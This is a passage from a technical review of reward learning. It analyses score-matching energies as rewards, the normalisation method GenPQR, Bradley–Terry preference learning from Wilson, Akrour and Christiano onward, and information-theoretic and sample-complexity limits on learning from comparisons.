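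EnergyFlow's much larger lead over IQ-Learn and NEAR does not measure the quality of its reward, which was not used in these tests. EnergyFlow generated its actions by denoising, whereas the inverse reinforcement learning methods trained their policies with SAC. Ji and colleagues also trained their version of EBIL adversarially, although the original was designed to avoid adversarial training, so their results are not a fair test of EBIL.

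Ji and colleagues then tested EnergyFlow on a physical robot with seven-jointed arms, using ten demonstrations per task. The robot put a bottle in a box and opened a drawer, succeeding in all 20 attempts from each of three starting positions. Sixty successes in 60 attempts are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5 per cent. This test also used the denoising policy, not the reward, and they report no results for other methods on the same robot.

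### The energy as a reward

To test the reward, Ji and colleagues trained new SAC agents on two RoboMimic tasks for 200,000 steps. They compared four signals: the raw energy, a "centred" version of it, a sparse reward for completing the task, and a detailed hand-written reward. Agents trained on the raw energy stopped improving early. Those trained on the centred energy came close to the success rate of agents trained on the hand-written reward, and adding the sparse reward to the centred energy worked best.

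Unlike the imitation scores, this is direct evidence that the energy can guide a new policy. But it covers only two tasks, with the same robot and dynamics as in the demonstrations.

The success rate also depended on the noise level at which Ji and colleagues evaluated the energy. On the task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, the rate was 95.3 per cent at t = 0.001, 88.4 per cent at t = 0.01 and 72.6 per cent at t = 0.5. The first two settings differ in noise by only 6 per cent, so some of the seven-point drop between them may be chance variation between training runs.

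Ji and colleagues claim in their abstract that the energy outperforms adversarial methods as a reward signal. Their reward experiment includes no adversarial reward, so this claim has no published support. Their imitation tables also omit GAIL and AIRL.

### What disappears with Z(s)

Score matching removes log Z(s), the soft value of the state, along with the integral. When the learner recovers the energy from its gradient, it gets

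−E(a, s) = Q(s, a) + c(s)

at temperature one, where c(s) is an arbitrary constant for each state. For the cart, Q is −2(a + 1)² − 2 when it is 2 units from the target and −2a² when it is at the target. The scores are −4(a + 1) and −4a, and integrating them gives −2(a + 1)² and −2a², each plus an unknown constant. The −2 that made the distant position worse has gone. The energy still ranks actions correctly at either position, but it contains no information about which position is better.

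An agent that maximises total reward chooses between states as well as actions, and a high offset c(s) rewards it for visiting s. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this offset is generally not potential-based shaping and can change the best policy.

Even ranking two actions within a state depends on accurate scores everywhere between them. Suppose a demonstrator places plates in two slots with actions near −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Close to either action, the score is practically the same whether the demonstrator uses the slots equally or favours one by four to one, because the density of the other peak there is smaller by a factor of about e²⁰⁰. The score depends noticeably on the peaks' relative heights only in the gap between them, where training data almost never fall at low noise. The Laplace approximation of 2012 could not account for distant peaks for a similar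 reason.

Demonstrations cannot determine V(s), because shaping can change it without changing the demonstrated policy, but a learner can compare policies without it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that using log π(a | s) as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. But computing log π(a | s) from an energy E(a, s) requires subtracting log ∫ exp(−E(a, s)) da from −E(a, s) in every state. Score matching can learn a policy without this integral, but using log π(a | s) as a reward still requires it.

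### Testing the centred energy

Ji and colleagues use a cheaper correction. They subtract the average energy of 16 random actions a′, drawn from a standard normal distribution, in the same state:

r̃(s, a) = −(E(a, s) − average of E(a′, s))

The constant c(s) appears in both terms and cancels, leaving log π(a | s) minus the average of log π(a′ | s). That average also varies from state to state, so centring replaces an arbitrary offset with a definite one that is not, in general, a shaping term either.

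The gripper example shows the effect. Centring the log-probabilities by averaging over the two possible moves gives these totals:

| Trajectory | True reward | Centred reward | Probability, true | Probability, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 2 | 1.22 | 53% | 62% |
| left, right | 0 | −0.78 | 7% | 8% |
| right, left | 1 | −0.22 | 20% | 15% |
| right, right | 1 | −0.22 | 20% | 15% |

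The maximum-entropy policy for the centred reward moves left first 70 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent in the demonstrations. The offset favours the state after a left move because the demonstrator's strong preference there lowers the average log-probability.

With continuous actions, the distortion can be severe. If the demonstrator's action in some state has mean m and standard deviation σ, the centred reward for action a is

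[1 + m² − (a − m)²] / (2σ²)

Suppose the last step of a task is to push a plate into its slot, with m = 1 and σ = 0.1. Pushing earns 100 and ends the run. Doing nothing, a = 0, earns 50 and leaves the robot free to push later, so an agent with a discount factor above ½ does better by waiting. With log π as the reward, pushing earns 1.4 and waiting earns −48.6 per step, so the agent pushes at once.

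Ji and colleagues' agents evidently did not get stuck like this, so centring can work in practice, but it is not guaranteed to work in general. Ji and colleagues attribute its success to a reward based on transitions between states. However, their formula contains only the current state and action and omits the next state, which a correct normalisation needs.

### Inverse reinforcement learning by classification and regression

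A method from 2025, generalized policy-to-Q-to-reward (GenPQR), includes the next state. It first estimates u(s, a) = log π(a | s) from the demonstrations. With a finite set of actions, this is a classification problem, and any classifier that outputs probabilities will do. The user then chooses a reference distribution μ over actions and states what the average reward under it is in each state:

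∫ μ(a | s) r(s, a) da = g(s)

This is the normalisation assumption. It selects one reward from all those that fit the behaviour. The second step solves

Q(s, a) = u(s, a) − g(s) + γE[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from μ

by repeated regression, and the reward is

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a′) under μ + g(s)

The Q in these equations is an ordinary Q-function for the policy μ, so it contains no logarithm of an integral. If the discount factor and g are both zero, the formula reduces to the centred log-probability. Otherwise, they generally differ because actions lead to different next states.

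In the gripper example, μ chooses left or right with equal probability. The true average rewards are 0.5 at the start, 1 after a left move and 0 after a right move. At the start, Q is −0.50 − 0.5 − 2.13 = −3.13 for left and −0.93 − 0.5 − 0.69 = −2.13 for right. The last term in each sum is the average Q in the next state, which centring leaves out. Subtracting the average of the two Q values, −2.63, and adding the true average reward at the start, 0.5, gives the correct rewards of 0 for left and 1 for right.

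A wrong normalisation does less harm than centring. If the user assumes an average reward of zero everywhere, the four trajectories get totals of 1, −1, 0 and 0. Each total is one point below the true total, so the model's probabilities do not change. The mistake would matter if the dynamics or the discount factor changed, or if someone interpreted the reward values themselves.

The continuous-action theorem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* replaces the sums with integrals and shows that the same formulas determine a unique reward. It requires log π to be bounded, which excludes a Gaussian over unlimited torques but allows many distributions over a limited range. The reference distribution must also have a density, so with ordinary continuous torques the user has to know the average reward over a spread of actions and cannot simply set the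 reward for zero torque.

The remaining action integrals are plain averages under μ, which the learner can estimate by drawing random actions. They contain no exponentials, so they avoid the extreme weights that make importance sampling fail. It is harder to estimate log π for actions that a precise demonstrator almost never takes. The method's error bound for finite action sets grows as the smallest action probability shrinks, and the continuous version has no error bound. An unnormalised energy cannot replace log π, because its offsets c(s′) would enter the reward through the next states.

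The experiments, on a simulated problem with five state variables and between 5 and 40 discrete actions, illustrate that a method can imitate well without recovering the reward. With five actions, a cloned policy and AIRL's policy predicted new actions almost equally well, with average negative log-likelihoods of 1.55 and 1.61, but AIRL's reward had a correlation of −0.01 with the true one. The test put AIRL at a disadvantage, because the true reward depended on the action and AIRL's reward network took only the state as input. GenPQR recovered a reward with a correlation of 0.72 from AIRL's policy and 0.81 from the cloned policy. Using log π directly as the reward gave a correlation of 0.37.

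If the user does not know g, they can estimate it from a second dataset. In a test with 20 actions, the researchers estimated the average reward in each state from 5,000 trajectories that recorded rewards but not actions. The mean squared error of the learned reward was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when they fixed the reward of one action at zero. No one has yet tested the method on continuous torques.

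## 2012–2017: comparing trajectories, and the move to short clips

Score matching avoids the partition function by changing what the learner estimates from demonstrations. Preference learning instead asks a person to choose between two trajectories, so a model of that choice needs a sum of only two terms.

### From all trajectories to two

In the maximum-entropy model, a person produces trajectory τ with probability exp(r(τ))/Z. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic and the robot can follow either τ₁ or τ₂ from the same starting state. If the person may use only these two, the probability of τ₁ is its share of their combined probability:

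P(τ₁ preferred) = [exp(r(τ₁))/Z] / [exp(r(τ₁))/Z + exp(r(τ₂))/Z]

Every term contains 1/Z, so it cancels. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(τ₁)) then gives

P(τ₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(τ₂) − r(τ₁))) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the two-move gripper example, left–left has a reward of 2 and a probability of 53 per cent, while right–left has a reward of 1 and a probability of 20 per cent. Left–left's share of their combined probability is 53/(53 + 20), or 73 per cent, which is σ(2 − 1).

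Starting with two options gives the same result. Let p be the probability of choosing τ₁, and maximise the entropy −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) while holding the average reward fixed. Setting the derivative to zero gives

log(p/(1 − p)) = β[r(τ₁) − r(τ₂)]

where β is the multiplier on the constraint. A larger β describes a more reliable judge. The learner cannot distinguish a reliable judge from a reward with a larger scale, so β is often set to 1.

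Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe demonstrations and comparisons as the same kind of choice from different sets of options. A person making a comparison chooses between the two trajectories on the screen, while a demonstrator chooses from everything they could have done, which the learner has to guess. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward. For example, if a demonstrator could not reach the better slot in a dish rack, a learner that assumes they could will infer that they disliked that slot.

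The two models differ when the dynamics are random. The 2008 formula multiplies exp(r(τ)) by the probability of the transitions, so a trajectory in which a plate lands in its slot after a one-in-ten bounce gets only a tenth of the weight that its reward alone would give it. The Bradley–Terry model leaves this factor out, which is sensible for modelling judgements because a person can like a lucky result as much as a reliable one.

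The models also differ for short segments. In the gripper example, moving right first gives a reward of 1 and moving left first gives none, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a person shown only these first moves will prefer right 73 per cent of the time. But a maximum-entropy demonstrator moves left first 61 per cent of the time, because a second left move then gives a reward of 2. Applying the Bradley–Terry model to segments therefore assumes that people judge a clip only by what happens in it, ignoring what could follow.

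### Fitting a reward without a forward problem

If a person prefers τ₁ and the model gave that choice probability P, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

(1 − P) × [∇r(τ₁) − ∇r(τ₂)]

This is the maximum-entropy gradient with the average over all trajectories replaced by an average over two. The learner needs only the reward network's output at each step of both trajectories, not a model of the dynamics or a policy.

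Suppose the reward for placing a plate is −θ times its final distance from the slot in centimetres, and a person repeatedly compares runs that end 1 cm and 4 cm away. At θ = 0.5, the model predicts that they will prefer the closer plate 82 per cent of the time. If they actually do so 80 per cent of the time, the learner lowers θ to 0.46, where σ(3θ) = 0.8. If they always prefer the closer plate, θ grows without limit, so the learner still needs a penalty on large weights or some allowance for the person's mistakes.

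Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, show how much computation this saves. They took five minutes on a laptop to sample 100,000 reward functions from the distribution of those consistent with a set of preferences. Earlier Bayesian methods for demonstrations had to find the optimal Q-function for every candidate reward, which would take more than 11 years for 100,000 candidates at one hour of reinforcement learning each. Part of the speed came from training most of the network beforehand and varying only its last layer, which let them store each trajectory's feature totals and reuse them.

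The forward problem, training a policy on the learned reward, still has to be solved, but no longer as part of every reward update.

### Short runs from a shared starting state

The early preference systems did not all take advantage of this. In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used comparisons to infer a target policy and not a reward. Each query showed two short runs from the same state, and the expert chose the one closer to what the target policy would have done. The learner measured closeness by d, the average distance between a run's states and actions and those of the target policy from the same start. The probability of preferring run 1 was

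Φ((d₂ − d₁)/σᵣ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function, and σᵣ sets how often the expert errs. To calculate d for a candidate policy, the learner had to simulate that policy from the starting state of every query. The method thus avoided Z but still required a simulator and many runs.

Wilson and colleagues tested it on four standard problems: swinging up a two-link robot, driving an underpowered car up a hill, balancing a pole on a cart, and balancing a bicycle. All had discrete actions, with five choices for the bicycle, and the policies had between 12 and 100 parameters. Most clips lasted 10 or 20 steps. The bicycle clips lasted 300 steps, which was still only a few seconds of riding.

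The learner found the target policy in all four tasks. On the hill-climbing task, it needed more than 500 random queries to do as well as with 50 chosen for their expected effect on its beliefs, and many of the random pairs of trajectories looked nearly identical. Choosing queries this way helped little with the two-link robot, where 25 random queries were enough, or with the bicycle.

A program that knew the target policy, rather than a person, answered all of these queries. It followed the same rule that the learner assumed, including the random errors. The experiments therefore show that the inference works when its model of the expert is correct, which is the easiest case.

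Starting both runs from the same state makes the comparison fair, but it requires a simulator that can start in any state, and someone has to choose useful ones. For the bicycle, Wilson and colleagues used only states close to balance, since from most others the bicycle falls whatever the rider does.

### Whole runs and few features

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, took the opposite approach and showed the expert whole trajectories. They had robot swarms in mind, where an engineer can recognise good collective behaviour but cannot demonstrate it or write a reward for each robot. In each round, the learner produced one new run and the expert said whether it was better than the best so far.

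The learner described a run by a list u, the fraction of time spent in each of several clusters of sensor and motor readings. It assumed that the value of a run was a weighted sum wᵀu, and looked for the smallest weights that satisfied

wᵀu(better) − wᵀu(worse) ≥ 1

for every answer, with a penalty for each violation. Christiano and colleagues later described these features as hand-coded, but in *APRIL* an algorithm formed the clusters automatically.

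To choose the next run, the learner considered the weights still consistent with the answers. Under each set of weights, it scored a candidate policy's run and the old favourite and kept the higher score. It looked for the policy that made the average of these higher scores as large as possible. This favours runs that might be a large improvement, even if they might also be worse.

The two test problems were the underpowered car, with three possible accelerations, and a simulated cancer treatment, in which the policy set a continuous drug dose each month for 12 months. In both, about 15 rankings were enough to match an IRL method that began with an expert trajectory. A program again supplied the rankings, for example by choosing the patient with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity.

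Two years later, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, added a model of the user's mistakes. In this model, the user always picks the better of two runs if their values differ by more than a threshold δ. Below the threshold, the chance of a correct choice falls linearly with the difference, reaching 50 per cent when the runs are equal in value. Because δ is unknown, the learner averages over a range of possible thresholds.

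In a grid-world test, the simulated user made more mistakes when the learner assumed a less competent user. With that assumption, the learner improved more slowly, so it kept showing the user poor runs that were hard to tell apart.

When mistakes were rare, this method needed an average of two answers to balance a pole and 15 to balance a bicycle. Akrour and colleagues compare these figures with about 15 and 20 for Wilson's method. Their bicycle policy also chose two continuous actions, the torque on the handlebars and the rider's displacement, while Wilson's chose from five discrete options. They then taught Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall, to reach a target posture such as a raised hand. This took 10 answers with 13 possible states and 24 answers with 20 states.

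Two yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most four candidate rewards, so most of the knowledge about the pole came from the nine bell-shaped features of its angle and angular velocity that the researchers used to describe each run, and from dynamics they had estimated from 33,000 recorded transitions. The answers were needed only to determine which features mattered. Researchers still use weighted sums of features when questions are scarce. *CRED* (2026), for example, learns the weights from choices between two trajectories.

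### Learning from clips with a neural network

Christiano and colleagues wanted to learn without engineered features on bodies with many more joints. Christiano and colleagues used a neural network with two layers of 64 units to predict the reward of each step from the robot's observation and action. Their system runs three processes at the same time:

1. the policy acts in the simulator and improves by TRPO, using the predicted reward;
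2. the system takes pairs of clips from these runs and shows them to a person;
3. the reward network trains on the answers collected so far.

On the simulated robots, each clip lasts 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. The person can choose either clip, declare a tie or click "can't tell". The system discards the pair if they can't tell. Otherwise it records two numbers, μ₁ and μ₂, which are 1 and 0 for a clear preference and ½ each for a tie. The network then minimises the cross-entropy loss

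L = −Σ [μ₁ log P₁ + μ₂ log P₂]

where P₁ and P₂ are the predicted probabilities of preferring each clip, and the sum covers all the answers.

In the Bradley–Terry model, errors become vanishingly rare as the difference between clips grows. Real people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10 per cent of answers are random, which gives

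P₁ = 0.9 × σ(r₁ − r₂) + 0.05

where r₁ and r₂ are the total predicted rewards of the clips. The table shows how often a person chooses the better option under each model, given the difference in value. Each model has its own units, so what matters is how the rows end.

| Model of the answers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 50% | 73% | 88% | 99.3% |
| Wilson and colleagues, σᵣ = 1 | 50% | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% |
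| Akrour and colleagues, δ = 2 | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Christiano and colleagues | 50% | 71% | 84% | 94% |

If the network scores one clip 10 points higher and the person picks the other, the plain Bradley–Terry loss is 10. With the 10 per cent allowance, the loss is 3.0, its maximum, so one accidental choice has a limited effect on the reward.

The system trains three reward networks, each on a random resample of the answers, then rescales their outputs and averages them. It also holds some answers back from each network and adjusts a penalty on large weights so that the loss on the held-back answers is 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss. This guards against the networks memorising a few hundred answers.

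The system also uses the three networks to choose queries. It draws ten times as many pairs as it will show and keeps those on which the networks' predictions vary most. A pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 is a good candidate. If all three networks predict that the clips are about equally good, with values of 0.5, the pair is unlikely to be chosen because the predictions don't vary.

A quarter of the comparisons use clips from the untrained policy at the start. The rate of comparisons then declines, reaching half its initial value after two million simulation steps. Later comparisons keep the reward up to date as the policy reaches new states, and an entropy bonus keeps the policy exploring while its reward changes.

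### Seven hundred answers

Christiano and colleagues tested this on eight simulated robot tasks, including the ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah. In the standard versions, a run ends when the robot falls, which reveals that falling matters, so they replaced the early ending with a penalty that the learner had to discover. They also dropped the penalties on large torques from the true reward because a viewer cannot see torques. This limits the use of video comparisons for a real arm, since an engineer who cares about motor wear would have to add the torque penalty by hand.

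For each task, people answered 700 queries. The researchers compared the results with those from 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic answers, which always favoured the clip with the higher true reward, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 700 answers, the policies came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on every task, though training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic answers, they did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward guides the policy earlier because it gives credit to behaviour that usually precedes success.

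Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On the ant task, however, they were clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer an ant that was standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but that bonus helped less.

These comparisons have weaknesses. Each human result is a single run, while the others average five runs, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for HalfCheetah and Reacher. The true rewards were also simple quadratic functions of positions, distances and velocities, so the tests provide little evidence about how many answers it would take to learn a complicated reward.

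Giving 700 answers takes 35 to 58 minutes at three to five seconds each. The human time ranged from 30 minutes to five hours across the experiments. The longest sessions were for Atari games, where people answered 5,500 queries per game. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. People saw less than 1 per cent of what the policies did.

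Comparisons were most clearly useful for behaviours that had no reward function. With 900 answers, given in under an hour, Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes this as 900 bits of feedback, the most that 900 two-way choices could provide. With 800 answers, HalfCheetah learned to move forward on one leg. The researchers gave these answers themselves and judged the results by eye.

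### Which parts mattered

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time, using 700 synthetic answers per robot task. One change that hurt performance was collecting all the answers at the beginning, because the reward network learned only part of the true reward and the policy exploited the gaps. In Pong, one such policy learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The almond-pouring cost function had failed for a similar reason.

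On some tasks, choosing queries by disagreement worked less well than choosing them at random. The researchers call their method a crude approximation and suggest choosing queries by their expected value instead, which became a research subject of its own.

They also replaced comparisons with numerical scores, training the network to predict the exact total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though an exact score contains far more information. This is probably because rewards on these tasks vary greatly in size, which makes the scores hard to fit, while a comparison depends only on which clip has the higher reward. In the Atari experiments, where the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither comparisons nor scores were consistently better. The scores in these tests were free of error, but people found it much harder to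 give consistent scores than consistent comparisons, so human scores would probably have done worse.

Cutting the clips to a single step also hurt. The system would have needed significantly more comparisons to reach the same results.

### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. A longer clip shows more of the motion, but neighbouring frames look alike, and the person's answer concerns only the clip's total reward. If a robot runs fast, stumbles and recovers, a preference for that clip does not show which steps the person liked. The network has to infer this from other comparisons.

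The best clip length depends on how long people take to answer. With very short clips, viewers spent most of their time working out what they were looking at, so a longer clip provided more information for about the same effort. Beyond a certain length, answering time grew roughly in proportion to the clip, so doubling the clip roughly doubled the effort but less than doubled the information. The researchers therefore aimed for the shortest clip in the proportional range, which led to clips of one to two seconds.

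This clip length will not suit every task. The policy trained on human comparisons for the game Qbert never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, suggest letting people adjust the length, or having the learner adapt the length to the level of detail it needs.

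Unlike Wilson's clips, these generally start from different states, because the system does not reset the simulator to a chosen state. A clip that begins in mid-stride can look better than one that begins on the ground, whatever the policy does next. The contractors' instructions included a line meant to prevent this: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." The good results suggest that people managed this well enough on these tasks, though the experiments did not test it separately.

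Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but used less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long. The time estimate is rough because a program made the comparisons in most of the earlier experiments. Apart from the shorter clips, the number of comparisons also rose because a network that starts without features has much more to learn than nine weights.

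## 2020–2026: how much one comparison can tell

Christiano and colleagues trained each of their simulated robots with 700 answers, which contained at most 700 bits about the reward and probably far fewer. The information in each answer depends on the two clips being compared and on the learner's prior over rewards.

### Information gain

The information gain of a question is the average amount by which its answer will reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward:

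information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | reward)]

Here H is entropy in bits. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is for the learner. The second measures how unpredictable it would still be if the learner knew the reward, averaged over the rewards it considers possible. This remaining unpredictability comes from the person's inconsistency, and the learner gains nothing from it. A two-way answer has at most 1 bit of entropy and the second term is never negative, so no comparison can give more than 1 bit.

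Suppose that a learner considers rewards A and B equally likely, and that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model. The table gives the gain from four possible questions.

| Under reward A | Under reward B | H(answer) | Average H(answer) once the reward is known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clip 1 better by 5 | clip 2 better by 5 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| clip 1 better by 1 | clip 2 better by 1 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
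| clip 1 better by 0.1 | clip 2 better by 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| clip 1 better by 5 | clip 1 better by 3 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

When the clips differ by only 0.1, the answer is close to random whichever reward is correct, and the learner would need more than 500 such answers to gain one bit of information. When both rewards favour clip 1, the learner can predict the answer with 97 per cent confidence, so it will rarely learn much from the answer.

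A completely unpredictable answer can therefore still reveal nothing about the reward. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with demonstrations. It uses information gain to choose the square of a small grid world where a demonstration should start. A rival method chose the squares where it could least predict the demonstrator's actions. One square was a jail that nobody could leave, so all actions there were equally good and the demonstrator picked among them at random. The rival method chose the jail every time and learned nothing.

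### Ten weights and one demonstration

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of ten features, and the learner wants to know each weight to within 1 per cent of its possible range. Each weight then has 100 distinguishable values, so identifying one weight takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, and identifying all ten takes about 66.4 bits. To do this reliably, the learner needs at least 67 two-way answers, even if every answer gives a full bit. At 0.16 bits per answer, it needs more than 400.

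A demonstration can carry more information than a comparison because it consists of many numbers. Suppose the intended torques vary ten times as much across plausible rewards as the demonstrator's accidental errors do. If both are normally distributed, each torque can carry up to ½ log₂(1 + 10²) = 3.3 bits. The 700 torques of a five-second motion could then carry up to about 2,300 bits, so a single demonstration could in principle determine all ten weights.

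In practice it will carry much less information, since neighbouring torques mostly reflect the same weights. Bajgar and colleagues' demonstrations averaged 8.8 steps. Each reduced uncertainty about the reward more than one action in a well-chosen state did, but less than 8.8 actions in separately chosen states. In a world with only three unknown rewards, one action in the right state was nearly as informative as a whole demonstration. The experiments used small grids and simulated demonstrators, and Bajgar and colleagues describe the work as a step towards continuous problems.

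### One direction at a time

Computing information gain requires a probability for every candidate reward. Fisher information is a simpler measure for a learner that already has a rough estimate of the weights θ and wants to refine it. Let δ be the difference between the feature totals of the two clips, so that the difference in reward is Δ = θᵀδ. Let y be 1 if the person prefers the first clip and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to θ is

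(y − σ(Δ)) δ

The Fisher information is the average of this gradient multiplied by its own transpose. The average of (y − σ(Δ))² is the variance of a yes-or-no answer, σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)), which is also the slope of the logistic function, σ′(Δ). Therefore

I = σ′(Δ) δδᵀ

The matrix δδᵀ has rank one, so each answer gives information about only one combination of the weights. If one run places the plate closer to its slot and the other is faster, the choice helps determine the trade-off between distance and time. If both runs were equally gentle, the choice gives no information about the weight on gentleness. Information from separate answers adds up, so a learner with ten unknown weights needs at least ten comparisons, with differences in independent directions, to have information about every combination.

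The factor σ′(Δ) is largest, 0.25, when the clips are tied, but clips can tie because they are nearly the same or because their differences cancel out. The near-ties in the earlier table were almost worthless because they were of the first kind. For an example of the second, suppose the true reward subtracts one point per centimetre and one point per second. A run that ends 1 cm from the slot after 6 seconds ties with one that ends 4 cm away after 3 seconds. Here δ has entries of 3 and −3, and the information along that direction is 0.25 × 18 = 4.5. If two runs instead take the same time and end 1 cm and 1.1 cm away, the information is only 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025. These runs would nearly tie under almost any weights, whereas a slight change in the trade-off between distance and time would break the tie between the fast run and the accurate one.

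The best questions therefore compare very different clips that the person finds about equally good. Finding such pairs requires some knowledge of the trade-off, which is one reason later algorithms use earlier answers to choose each question.

### The sign is easier to learn than the size

By Δ = 5, σ′(Δ) has fallen to 0.0066. People choose the better clip 99.3 per cent of the time at that difference and 99.995 per cent of the time at a difference of 10, so their answers have saturated and look almost the same in both cases. A comparison at Δ = 5 still gives 0.94 bits to a learner that does not know which clip is better, as the earlier table shows. But if the learner knows that clip 1 is better and is unsure whether the difference is 5 or 10, the same question gives 0.003 bits.

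*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the average number of answers any strategy needs to determine which option is better in every pair on a list. For a single pair and a 5 per cent risk of error, the bound is 2.12/D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in natural logarithms, from the person's answers to a fair coin. The table compares this bound with the number of answers needed to estimate the size of the difference between the options with a standard error of 10 per cent, calculated from the Fisher information.

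| Difference Δ | Better clip chosen | σ′(Δ) | Minimum answers to establish which is better | Answers to estimate Δ to within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.249 | 1,700 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 19 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 5 | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 3 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 3 | 22,000 |

A difference of about 2.4 is the easiest to measure, and even that takes 230 answers. A robot does not always need an estimate of the size, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged, but it does need estimates of how much one feature matters relative to another and how much a rare success is worth.

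Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, give an example in which a perfect judge usually prefers the worse policy. One policy earns a reward of 1 in a tenth of its runs and nothing in the rest, while another always earns 0.01. The first earns ten times as much on average but wins only 10 per cent of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it wins 52 per cent, because the judge picks almost at random when the difference is 0.01 and more reliably when it is 0.99, and this inconsistency reveals the size of the rewards. Xu and colleagues also prove that, with perfect judges, three policies can each beat the next in a circle, which leaves no best policy.

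### Which step earned the reward

A person who compares two clips judges their total rewards. If the rewards of 100 steps vary independently and by equal amounts, each step accounts for 1 per cent of the variance in the total. The correlation between one step's reward and the total is √0.01 = 0.1. With normally distributed rewards, a judge who always picks the better clip will pick the one with the better first step only 53 per cent of the time. Each choice gives about 0.003 bits of information about that step.

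Credit assignment is the problem of dividing a total among the steps that produced it. It is one reason short clips gave more information per frame than long ones in 2017. Xu and colleagues regard it as the main reason preference-based reinforcement learning is harder than the dueling bandit problem, in which a learner compares single choices rather than sequences.

In practice, a learner applies the same reward function to all 100 steps. The calculation would be hopeless if each step had its own unrelated reward. If a running robot stumbles early in one clip and late in another, both answers help determine the penalty for stumbling. But the learner cannot separate the effects of features that always occur together. If every fast clip in the data is also rough, δ always contains the same mixture of speed and roughness, and further answers only make the estimate of the mixture's value more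 precise.

### Counting comparisons

Theorists have tried to calculate how many comparisons a learner needs to find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best. An upper bound is a number of comparisons with which some algorithm is known to succeed, and a lower bound is a number below which no algorithm can always succeed. A very large upper bound does not prove that a problem is hard, since a better algorithm or proof may reduce it.

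Xu and colleagues gave the first guarantee for a finite number of comparisons. In the simpler version, a simulator can start in any state, and the algorithm works backwards from the last step. In each state, it compares runs that begin with different actions and then follow the policy already chosen for the later steps. If people's preferences are consistent enough, this takes on the order of T²|S||A|/ε² comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Their lower bound is on the order of |S||A|/ε², so the algorithm is within a factor of about T² of the best possible.

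For the seven-joint arm on the ten-bin grid, |S||A| is 10²¹, so the lower bound rules out learning a reward that can take an unrelated value for every state and action. Preference learning for such an arm is feasible only if the reward has far fewer parameters.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that each step's reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Their upper bound on the number of comparisons grows as κ²d²/ε², multiplied by a power of the horizon. The numbers of states and actions do not appear in it. The factor κ is the largest possible value of 1/σ′(Δ):

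κ = 2 + exp(r_max) + exp(−r_max)

where r_max is the highest total reward that any trajectory can earn. (One formula in the paper has 2r_max in the exponents, but a later section and direct calculation both give r_max.)

The factor comes from saturation. The algorithm collects all its trajectories before requesting any comparisons. It repeatedly picks two policies whose average features differ in a direction that earlier pairs covered poorly, which makes the sum of the matrices δδᵀ large in every direction. But the Fisher information also contains σ′(Δ), which depends on the unknown reward, so the proof has to use its smallest possible value.

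If each step can earn up to 0.1 points, a run of 50 steps has an r_max of 5 and κ² is about 23,000. For 100 steps, r_max is 10 and κ² is about 490 million. Doubling the task length therefore multiplies the bound by more than 20,000, without counting the increase from the power of the horizon that also appears in it. Dividing all rewards by ten would not help, because the Bradley–Terry model would then describe a much less reliable judge.

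### Asking about single actions

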